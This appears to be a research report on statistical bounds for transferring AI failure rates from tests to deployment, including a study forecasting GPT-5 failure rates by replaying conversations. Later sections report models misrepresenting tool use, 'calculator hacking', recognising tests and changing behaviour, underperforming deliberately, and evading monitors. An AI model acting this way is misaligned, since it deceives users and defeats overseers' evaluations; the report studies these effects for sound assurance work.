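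A total variation distance of 0.02 allows 2% of uses to move to inputs that always fail, however rare those inputs were in the test. Further testing that lowers the test bound from 0.1% to 0.001% therefore barely lowers the deployment bound. Under a chi-square limit, the deployment bound falls only with the square root of the test rate. A divergence of 1 allows inputs that made up 0.1% of the test to become 33 times as common, and inputs that made up 0.001% to become over 300 times as common. A limit on the density ratio applies the same maximum factor to all inputs, so a low test rate remains low in deployment.

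The ratio limit is also a much stronger assumption, because it has to hold for every input on which the system might fail. Logs can show that coding requests make up 5% of the test and 25% of deployment, a ratio of five. But if requests about one obscure programming library are 50 times as common in deployment as in the test, nobody will notice unless they think to count them. Calculating *B* from broad kinds of request assumes that the mix within each kind is the same in deployment as in the test.

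Testers can avoid ratios between kinds of request by making a separate claim for each kind. If the failure rate is at most 0.1% for every kind, such as coding or medical questions, it is at most 0.1% for any mixture of them. With ten kinds, this takes 2,995 trials without a failure in each, or about 30,000 in total.

The number of graded answers needed rises quickly as a system's true error rate approaches the permitted limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this number for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. If such a system may be wrong in 10% of its answers and is actually wrong in 5%, a tester needs 179 graded answers for an 80% chance of supporting a single overall claim. Separate claims for 50 groups require 450 answers per group. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, they require 13,407 per group.

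Published comparisons of tests and real use rarely contain a number that fits these formulas. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On two measures of similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

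That is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but a similarity score can't serve as a density ratio, because a failure may depend on a detail of wording that hardly affects the score. Kaur also points out that the real queries come from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. The benchmarks could be close to real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

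### Inputs missing from the test

If an input never occurs in the test but does occur in deployment, its density ratio is infinite. Without a further assumption, the tester has to allow for the system failing on it every time. If a share *u* of deployment consists of such inputs, and no other input is more than *B* times as common as in the test, then

$$p_P\le B\,p_Q+u.$$

If the test doesn't cover 1% of deployment cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Even if the system never failed on the other 99%, the bound would still be 1%.

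Testers also need evidence about the share of deployment requests that the test didn't cover. If a tester checks 299 randomly chosen deployment requests and all of them belong to kinds that the test included, at most 1% of requests are uncovered, at 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 requests, again all covered. A program can easily check them when coverage depends on the language or length of a request, but someone has to decide what counts as covered when it depends on the subject.

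It is often better to block uncovered inputs. If the test had only English prompts of up to 2,000 words, the operator could reject everything else, and the uncovered share would fall to whatever the filter lets through. A tester could also assume that the system fails on at most 20% of uncovered inputs, which would add 0.2% to the bound instead of 1%, but the 20% assumption would need evidence from outside the test.

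### When the system behaves differently

None of these bounds accounts for a change in the model's behaviour between the test and deployment. If the input distribution stays the same, every density ratio is 1 and both distances are zero, but a new system prompt could still make the model fail ten times as often.

The tester therefore needs a separate assumption about how much the behaviour can change. If the system is at most three times as likely to fail on any input as it was in the test, the upper bound triples, and the 0.5% bound for a changed mix becomes 1.5%. If the tester assumes only that the outcome changes in at most 1% of uses, the bound rises by one percentage point, which is large compared with a rare failure rate. A limit on total variation distance has the same problem.

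Running the same prompts on the old and new configurations can indicate the size of the change. Testing the configuration that users will get is simpler. Neither method works if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

### Lower bounds and exact rates

Lower bounds are easier to carry over, because the linking assumption only has to cover the inputs where the tester found failures. Suppose a model fails on 30% of questions about combining two particular medicines, and one in 10,000 user requests is such a question. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.003%, or 30 failures per million requests, because failures on other requests can only raise it.

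The same evidence barely constrains the upper bound, since it leaves 99.99% of requests unexamined. Even the lower bound depends on the model behaving as it did in the test and on the tested questions resembling the ones people ask about those medicines. If a red team chose the wording to provoke failures, the 30% applies only to questions worded like that. Without a figure for how common the questions are, the overall lower bound is zero.

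Additive distances are just as unhelpful for lower bounds. If the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is 0.02, a test that supports a failure rate of "at least 1%" supports no lower bound above zero in deployment, because the failing inputs might never occur there.

An exact rate is the hardest claim to carry over from the test to deployment. The deployment rate equals the test rate multiplied by the average density ratio, deployment to test, of the test failures. This multiplier is above 1 if failing inputs are more common in deployment than in the test, and below 1 if they are less common.

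For example, a test might contain equal numbers of ordinary and provocative prompts, with failure rates of 0.1% and 1.9%, for an overall rate of 1%. If 1% of real requests are provocative, the system will fail about 0.12% of the time. If 90% are provocative because attackers are sending them, it will fail about 1.7% of the time. Someone who knows only the overall test rate can't tell whether the rate in deployment will be higher or lower. The 4 failures in 328 prompts from the Claude 2 model card have the same problem, since the difference between the test rate and the deployment rate depends on how common those four prompts are in real use.

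### Reweighting the test results

If the density ratios are known, the tester can correct the estimate by weighting each failure by its density ratio, as in importance sampling. In importance sampling, though, the tester chooses the test distribution to make failures easy to find, whereas here the test distribution is already fixed.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few inputs with high ratios can dominate it. An estimate from *n* reweighted trials is roughly as precise as one from $n/(1+\chi^2)$ deployment trials, so a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1 halves the effective size of the test.

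After a clean test, the reweighted estimate is zero whatever the ratios are. The tester can still get an upper bound by keeping each prompt with probability $w(x)/B$. The remaining prompts are a random sample from the deployment distribution, so the exact formula applies to them. If $B$ is 5, about 599 of 2,995 clean prompts remain, which gives a bound of 0.5%, the same as multiplying the original 0.1% bound by five.

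Priye and colleagues tried this on CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. Their system sorts each request by what the user wants and answers only if a confidence score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of the system's answers should be right. Out-of-scope requests, which match nothing the assistant can do, made up 6.25% of the evaluation data. In the experiment, the researchers raised the share of these requests in deployment to as much as 30%.

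| Method at 30% out-of-scope requests | Answers that were right | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, no correction | 75.3% | not reported |
| Reweighting with the exact ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Without a correction, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, although the system was certified to get at most a tenth wrong. Reweighting with the exact ratios restored the guarantee, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated ratios, it answered more but missed the 90% target. The experimenters could calculate exact ratios only because they had created the shift themselves, whereas a developer usually has to estimate them.

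A common way to estimate ratios is to train a simple model to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs. If the model estimates that an input is four times as likely to come from deployment as from the test, the input gets a ratio of about four. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that this method can fail without warning. The experiment used four classifiers that flag harmful prompts, each with an added layer that returns a set of possible labels meant to include the correct one 90% of the time.

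For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the ratios separated old inputs from new ones perfectly. It had only a few hundred examples, each described by hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it could always find some difference. It scored every old input as unlike the new ones, so they all received the minimum weight allowed. Because the weights were equal, the correction had no real effect. The effective sample size, a standard check on reweighting, was at its maximum of 300, which testers would normally take as a good sign.

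Reducing each description to 32 numbers largely fixed this in the cases Leong checked. On a set of public jailbreak prompts, the share of label sets containing the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights became equal again. Leong measured the improvement on only one kind of shift. In addition, all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the experiment changed more than the mix of inputs.

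### Relying on a margin

A developer who can't estimate the ratios may hope that the margin between the bound and the threshold is large enough to cover the shift. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that checks medical summaries written by a language model. The software marks important sentences in the patient's record that the summary seems to have left out, so that a clinician can review them. The target was to miss, on average, at most 15% of the omissions in a document.

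Bedi and colleagues set the software's thresholds on each of five document collections in turn and used them on the other four, giving 20 combinations. The average share of missed omissions stayed within 15% in 19 of them and was 15.5% in the other. This worked because the thresholds were cautious. The software missed only 2% to 10% of omissions on the collections they were set for.

The individual results varied much more than "19 out of 20" suggests. Thresholds set on radiology reports missed 2.1% of omissions there but 11.1% in scientific articles. Thresholds set on hospital records missed 10.3% there and 0.4% in radiology reports. Most of the combinations would have failed a 5% target, and a developer who knew only the result on the original collection couldn't have predicted which.

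The margin was smaller for the part of the software that flags invented statements in the summaries. The target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged invented sentence. In one collection of discharge records, the rate was 12.7% when the software's thresholds came from a random selection of documents. It rose to 17.5% when they came from the shorter documents and the test used the longer ones, which have more room for errors. Bedi and colleagues recommend setting new thresholds whenever the documents change, since their guarantee doesn't cover any of these transfers.

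A shift can also exceed any margin. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated language models to classify network traffic and return a set of labels that would usually include the right one. On traffic from another dataset, none of the sets included the right label in any of the 12 combinations tested. In some combinations, the model's top guess was still right up to 78% of the time, so a guarantee can fail after a shift even when accuracy stays good. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, a warning sign that an operator could see without knowing the right labels.

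### Taking a fresh sample from deployment

The most reliable way to make a claim about deployment is to sample from deployment. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this to power grids. Grid operators need to know whether losing any one line would overload another. A full calculation for every line takes too long, so they use a quick approximation to decide which lines to skip.

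Manoharan first used past data to set the cut-off for skipping cases, so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would be overloads. When the load on the grid increased, that share rose to between 50% and 86% on two of the three networks. On the largest network, the approximation predicted no overload for 97% of a group of cases that all caused one, and no cut-off could have separated those from the safe cases. Reweighting the past data would have required the ratio between past and present conditions, which nobody knew.

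The solution was to take a small random sample of the current cases, run the full calculation on them, and skip others only if the exact upper bound from the sample was at most 15%. The bound remains valid however much the grid has changed, because the sample is drawn from the same cases the claim covers. If the approximation is poor, the operator must run more full calculations, but the bound is still valid. On the three networks, the method saved 29% to 75% of the calculations.

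An AI developer can do something similar by grading a random sample of real requests and responses and computing the exact bound from the results. That needs no assumption about density ratios or missing inputs, and it accounts for any change in behaviour. But claiming a failure rate of at most 0.1% still takes 2,995 graded responses without a failure. Graders of AI outputs also make mistakes, whereas grid engineers can rely on their full calculation to identify overloads. Users have already received the responses by the time anyone grades them, so the bound describes a past period. Applying it to the next month again requires a linking assumption, though a more plausible one than a benchmark would need.

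Unlike reweighting, fresh labels can also help when the system's behaviour has changed. In another CLINC experiment, Priye and colleagues left the inputs alone and turned a fraction of the system's confident correct answers into errors. When that fraction was 5%, resetting the threshold with new labels brought accuracy on answered requests back to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed in any repetition, so the system answered nothing. That was presumably the right result, because about a tenth of even its most confident answers were now wrong.

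### How quickly monitors notice a shift

Developers can't grade fresh samples all the time, so they may want a monitor to detect when an old claim no longer applies. Leong tested one that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with its scores on earlier traffic. In 800 runs, the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to a set that was mostly harmful. The monitor detected the switch without a false alarm in 86.8% of runs. When it used the last 100 prompts for the comparison, it reacted after about 40 prompts on average.

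An abrupt and complete switch is the easiest change to detect. In a simulation that mixed the new prompts into ordinary traffic, the same monitor detected them at least 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of the traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, the smallest tested, after about 930 prompts.

Even 4% is a large shift for a claim about rare failures. If 1% of traffic moves to inputs on which the system always fails, a failure rate of 0.1% rises above 1%. A monitor that reliably detects only larger shifts could therefore miss a rise to more than ten times the rate the developer claimed.

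Making the monitor more sensitive also produces more false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless traffic with a harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Calibrating the monitor on a realistic mixture should lower that rate. Attacks designed to fool the classifier are a harder problem because they also make its scores look normal. In a small experiment with 22 such attacks, the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

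A monitor that uses human labels doesn't depend on the classifier's scores, but it can be slow. Priye and colleagues labelled 5% of traffic and checked for changes at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, their monitor detected a 2.5% change in behaviour only 11.3% of the time.

Increases in rare failures take even longer to detect. If a failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 1,100 labelled responses to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If people label 5% of traffic, the system will have handled about 22,000 requests by then and failed about 110 times.

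## How test rates have compared with rates after release

After releasing a model, a developer can grade real conversations to check the failure rates it forecast beforehand. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of failure in several GPT-5 models.

OpenAI's usual safety tests can't supply such forecasts directly, because they use difficult prompts on which earlier models did badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but only 0.063% of its replies in ordinary use contained harassment, a rate about 330 times lower. Failure rates of 0.0% were no better as forecasts. Four successive models had that result on the difficult prompts about extremism, while the rate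 in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The alternative is to simulate the new model's deployment with conversations that users had with the previous one:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
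3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader measures how often each known kind of failure occurs, and that share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

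The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer, and left out business customers, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The measured rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

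GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the two rates comparable, but it hides any error the grader makes in both. For example, OpenAI traced a poor score on hate in its GPT-5.5 tests to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### Blinded and retrospective forecasts

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome. The researchers calculated those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

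The researchers first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. The published forecasts are the April ones, so they were made blind but with the revised method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls them preregistered without mentioning the change.

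The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. In one, they had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse compared with simpler forecasts.

### How close the exact rates were

The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 7 or 15. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

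| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, correctly forecasting that the rate would triple. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

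Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this comes from common failures staying common and rare ones staying rare. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the measured rates, compared with 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this "same rate as last time" forecast. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted, and averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. Randomly swapping the two forecasts within categories would give the simulation at least as good a result 66% of the time (*p* = 0.66), so the data don't support the hypothesis.

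This average depends mostly on common failures. The simulation's largest loss, on fabricated facts, almost cancelled its largest gain, on lying about tools. The simulation would have been slightly behind even without calculator hacking, which put it further behind.

Part of the problem is that the simulation has a bias that stays the same from model to model. It put harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both about a third or more below the rates in use. Repeating the old rate avoids this bias, which helps a lot when little has changed. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

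The simulation was more accurate than OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests in six of the nine categories where such tests exist (*p* = 0.047). The researchers converted the test scores into rates using the relationship between the two in earlier models. They caution that this result isn't confirmatory, because it depends on a correction they made after seeing the outcomes. The original March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, didn't significantly beat either alternative.

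### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may only need to know whether a failure will become more or less common. In 13 cases, a disallowed-content rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult-prompt tests did so in 7.

Three of the difficult-prompt tests' six errors were on extremism, where every model scored 0.0% and the researchers counted the tie as an error. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to measure its advantage well.

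Nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both close to chance. A forecast of a small increase is therefore weak evidence of any increase. The blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts cover only four of the 13 larger changes, and the simulation got all four right.

### A threshold for new kinds of failure

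The researchers also preregistered an at-most claim, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They derived this threshold as follows:

- They would audit about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4.
- They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times.
- They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, so the Bonferroni correction left a 0.5% risk of error for each.

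The threshold is the rate at which a new kind would appear fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%. With *N* for the number of conversations and θ for the threshold, this is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}=0.005,$$

which gives 0.00286%, or one conversation in 35,000. At that rate, a new kind of failure would appear 20 times on average in the sample.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis. If the audit is as sensitive as the researchers assumed, they can reject the possibility of a new kind with a rate above the threshold. But the only evidence for its sensitivity is that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before release. If the audit needed 30 appearances to notice a new kind, the same calculation would give a threshold of 0.0066%.

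This claim is based on real conversations from two weeks in March 2026, so it doesn't depend on how well a simulation matches deployment. It doesn't cover very rare failures or the 20 known categories, most of which occurred at rates above the threshold.

### Why more samples wouldn't have fixed the worst miss

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed between the two models, or because the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations:

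| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in use | The environment |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replaying its own | The conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in use | Both |

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

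Sampling error was much too small to explain the miss. If the forecast came from about 200,000 simulated replies, the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, then 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. The exact 95% upper bound for three cases is 3.9 per 100,000, only a ninth of the measured rate of 35.2. Millions more replies would have given a more precise estimate of how often GPT-5.4 does this in the simulation, but the forecast was meant to predict the rate after release.

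Reweighting the conversations wouldn't have helped much either, because the model behaved differently on the same inputs. The developer could have checked for this problem before release by having the old model replay its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its known rates in use.

Ordinary tests can have similar faults. OpenAI misconfigured HealthBench when it tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, and revised the scores after finding the mistake (OpenAI, 2026).

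Changes in the conversations still matter. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Using only the latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, although some of the variation may come from changes OpenAI made to system prompts during those weeks.

Simulation is harder when the model works as an agent, because its tools act on files and websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, another model imitated the tools' responses, and a GPT-5.4 judge tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. When the imitating model had little information about the original setting, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the model had access to the original run,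 the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A more discerning judge might still notice differences.

### The margin an at-most claim would have needed

Before release, OpenAI could have claimed that each failure rate would be at most the forecast multiplied by some margin. Williams and colleagues don't report how often such claims would have held, so the counts below were calculated for this report from their tables. They cover the 20 GPT-5.4 categories and treat the one tie as a correct claim.

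| Margin | Claims that hold, from the simulation | Claims that hold, from GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 2 times | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 3 times | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 4 times | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 6 times | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| About 21 times | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Without a margin, most of the claims would have been false. A margin of four would have made 19 of them true, but choosing it from this table would mean choosing it after seeing the results. It is fairer to set the margin from earlier releases. Across nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the largest underestimate was a factor of about four, for violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2. A margin slightly above that would have made the claims true for 19 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, all except calculator hacking.

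One miss in 20 categories isn't enough to claim 95% confidence for the next model. Even if the categories were independent trials, that result would be consistent with a long-run miss rate of up to 22%. The categories also share an environment, so one fault in it could affect many of them.

The old rates needed a smaller margin than the simulation to cover every category, because they were closer to the actual rate for calculator hacking. A cautious developer could calculate both forecasts and use the higher one. For GPT-5.4, this would have reduced the margin needed to cover all 20 categories from 21 to about 3.5.

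### What outside auditors can learn from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have access to private conversations. To find out how well auditors could do without that access, the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The people whose chats it contains had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let the collectors publish their conversations.

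Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but unreliable for any single comparison.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models and 19 categories were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in use. If the same errors applied to the model under test, an auditor who measured 10 failures per 100,000 replies could multiply by 11 and claim a rate of at most 0.11%. That bound may be useful for a threshold of 1%, but not for one of 0.05%.

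Prompts from WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, even though the old conversations came from models that didn't do this. An auditor can therefore use old prompts to find a new model's faults, at least in ordinary chat.

The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with agents and tools as for the others. A few very large errors probably account for that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll also give an average error of only 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, most of which are among these six. Either way, an auditor shouldn't use chat data to bound the failure rates of agents.

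Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This is unsurprising, because a grader can rarely tell from the reply alone how unsure the model was.

The larger obstacle is that only OpenAI could calculate these errors. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and it may represent other companies' users less well. Sheahan and Carroll used it to rank 15 models from four companies, and the order closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool. But agreement on a ranking doesn't show that either method gives the right failure rates. If other developers published their failure rates in use for the same categories, auditors could work out the margin each company's models need.

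### When the model recognises the test

Failure rates in testing and deployment can also differ because a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. This evaluation awareness is one reason to use real conversations in evaluations.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many of these had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

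A traditional test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in deployment. In a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 classified only about one conversation in 10,000 as real use, compared with 94.6% of real conversations. Conversations that look real were therefore about 9,500 times as common in deployment as in the test. If a model behaves differently when a conversation looks real, multiplying an upper bound of 0.1% by that ratio gives a figure far above 100%, so the test places no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

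A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it. In 27% of scheming test runs, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, without being asked, that it was in an alignment test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Nearly all of the mentions in scheming tests came from one test of whether the model would sabotage safety work. In eight of the 15 scheming tests it never mentioned being tested, although it could identify almost every one when asked. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

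Evidence indicates that a model's awareness of being tested changes its measured failure rate. OpenAI reports that its model o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. It also cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where awareness affected the results of alignment tests. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of its training, although that stage included no alignment tests.

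A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always shift its failure rate in the same direction. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the task itself. Between an earlier stage of training and o3's release, metagaming in a test of deliberate underperformance rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test of falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Other training took place in between, so these figures don't isolate the effect of awareness. But a model that recognises a test can also misjudge what the tester wants, for example by concluding that it should follow harmful instructions, so neither an upper nor a lower bound from the test can safely be applied after release.

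Simulated deployment reduces this problem but may not remove it. GPT-5.2 was judging replays of its own conversations, and a more capable model might notice signs that GPT-5.2 missed.

### How much assurance alignment tests give

There is disagreement over what a low failure rate in an alignment assessment shows when the model recognises that it is being tested. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned, because the model recognised the tests so often.

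Suppose an aligned model would pass a test 99% of the time, and a misaligned model that recognises the test would pass 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. If the misaligned model didn't recognise the test and passed 30% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 3.3.

OpenAI's case for Astra relies partly on such tests. In one, the model faces a difficult or impossible task, and the tester checks whether it acts beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The difference is large enough to suggest that behaviour changed, but the change could be limited to tests. Without the number of trials, the 0% also gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

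OpenAI also has evidence that is less exposed to Apollo's objection, because it is based on real tasks, which should look less like tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and that OpenAI's monitors are less able to detect Astra's misbehaviour in some adversarial tests. If the monitors were half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often.

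OpenAI responds that the findings about monitoring come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions in its alignment tests overall. The second point relies on test results of the kind that Apollo questions. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and it accepts that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of tests, but failures that the monitors miss remain just as uncertain.

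## Writing the claim and checking someone else's

Suppose a company will release an assistant only if at most 1% of its answers to a certain group of requests are failures. The company sets this threshold and defines failure before the test. Its testers draw 300 request templates at random from a large pool, write ten variants of each, and collect one answer to each of the 3,000 prompts. A language model grades the answers and flags none as failures.

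The failure rate is at most 0.10%, a tenth of the threshold, if the prompts are independent, the grader is perfect and the deployment matches the test. Without those assumptions, the bound rises to 0.90%, just below the threshold.

### From the count to the bound

| Step | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent prompts and a perfect grader | 0.10% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template | 0.14% |
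| Grader credited with catching only 80% of failures | 0.18% |
| No input more than four times as frequent in deployment as in the test | 0.71% |
| Overall confidence restored to 95% | 0.90% |

The first figure comes from the exact formula, $1-0.05^{1/3000}$.

For the correlation between variants of a template, the testers take an upper limit of 0.1 from an earlier test that did produce failures. In the beta-binomial model, a correlation of 0.1 means that $a+b=9$. The bound is the failure rate $a/9$ at which all 300 templates would pass on all ten variants 5% of the time:

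$$\left(\prod_{j=0}^{9}\frac{9-a+j}{9+j}\right)^{300}=0.05.$$

The solution is $a=0.0128$, which gives 0.143%.

In a separate check, the grader caught 45 of 50 known failures, or 90%. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% would catch at least 45 about 5% of the time, so the testers assume a sensitivity of only 80%. Dividing 0.143% by 0.8 gives 0.18%, and allowing for inputs that are up to four times as frequent in deployment raises this to 0.71%.

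The testers can't attach 95% confidence to the 0.71%, because it depends on two statements that each have 95% confidence. If 100 teams did the same work, about five might set their bound on the flagged rate too low, and about five might overstate their grader's sensitivity. In the worst case these would be ten different teams, so only 90 would have both statements right. Even if the mistakes were independent, the confidence in both statements together would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.

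To restore 95% confidence overall, the testers can use 97.5% confidence for each statement. The bound on the flagged rate then rises to 0.176% and the bound on sensitivity falls to 78.2%, so the final bound is 4 × 0.176% / 0.782, or 0.90%. If they had estimated the limit of four from a sample of usage logs, they would have to split the 5% risk of error among three statements.

The company can now write its claim:

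> With 95% confidence, the assistant will fail, as our test plan defines failure, on at most 0.9% of single requests of the kinds in our templates. This assumes that the assistant responds to each request as it did in the test, that no request is more than four times as common in use as in the test, that outcomes within a template have a correlation of at most 0.1, and that the grader catches real failures as reliably as it caught the 50 known ones.

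A reader who doubts one of these assumptions can calculate what remains of the claim without it:

- If some requests could be ten times as frequent in use as in the test, the bound is 2.2%.
- If 1% of requests are of kinds that the templates don't cover, the bound for all requests is 1.9%.
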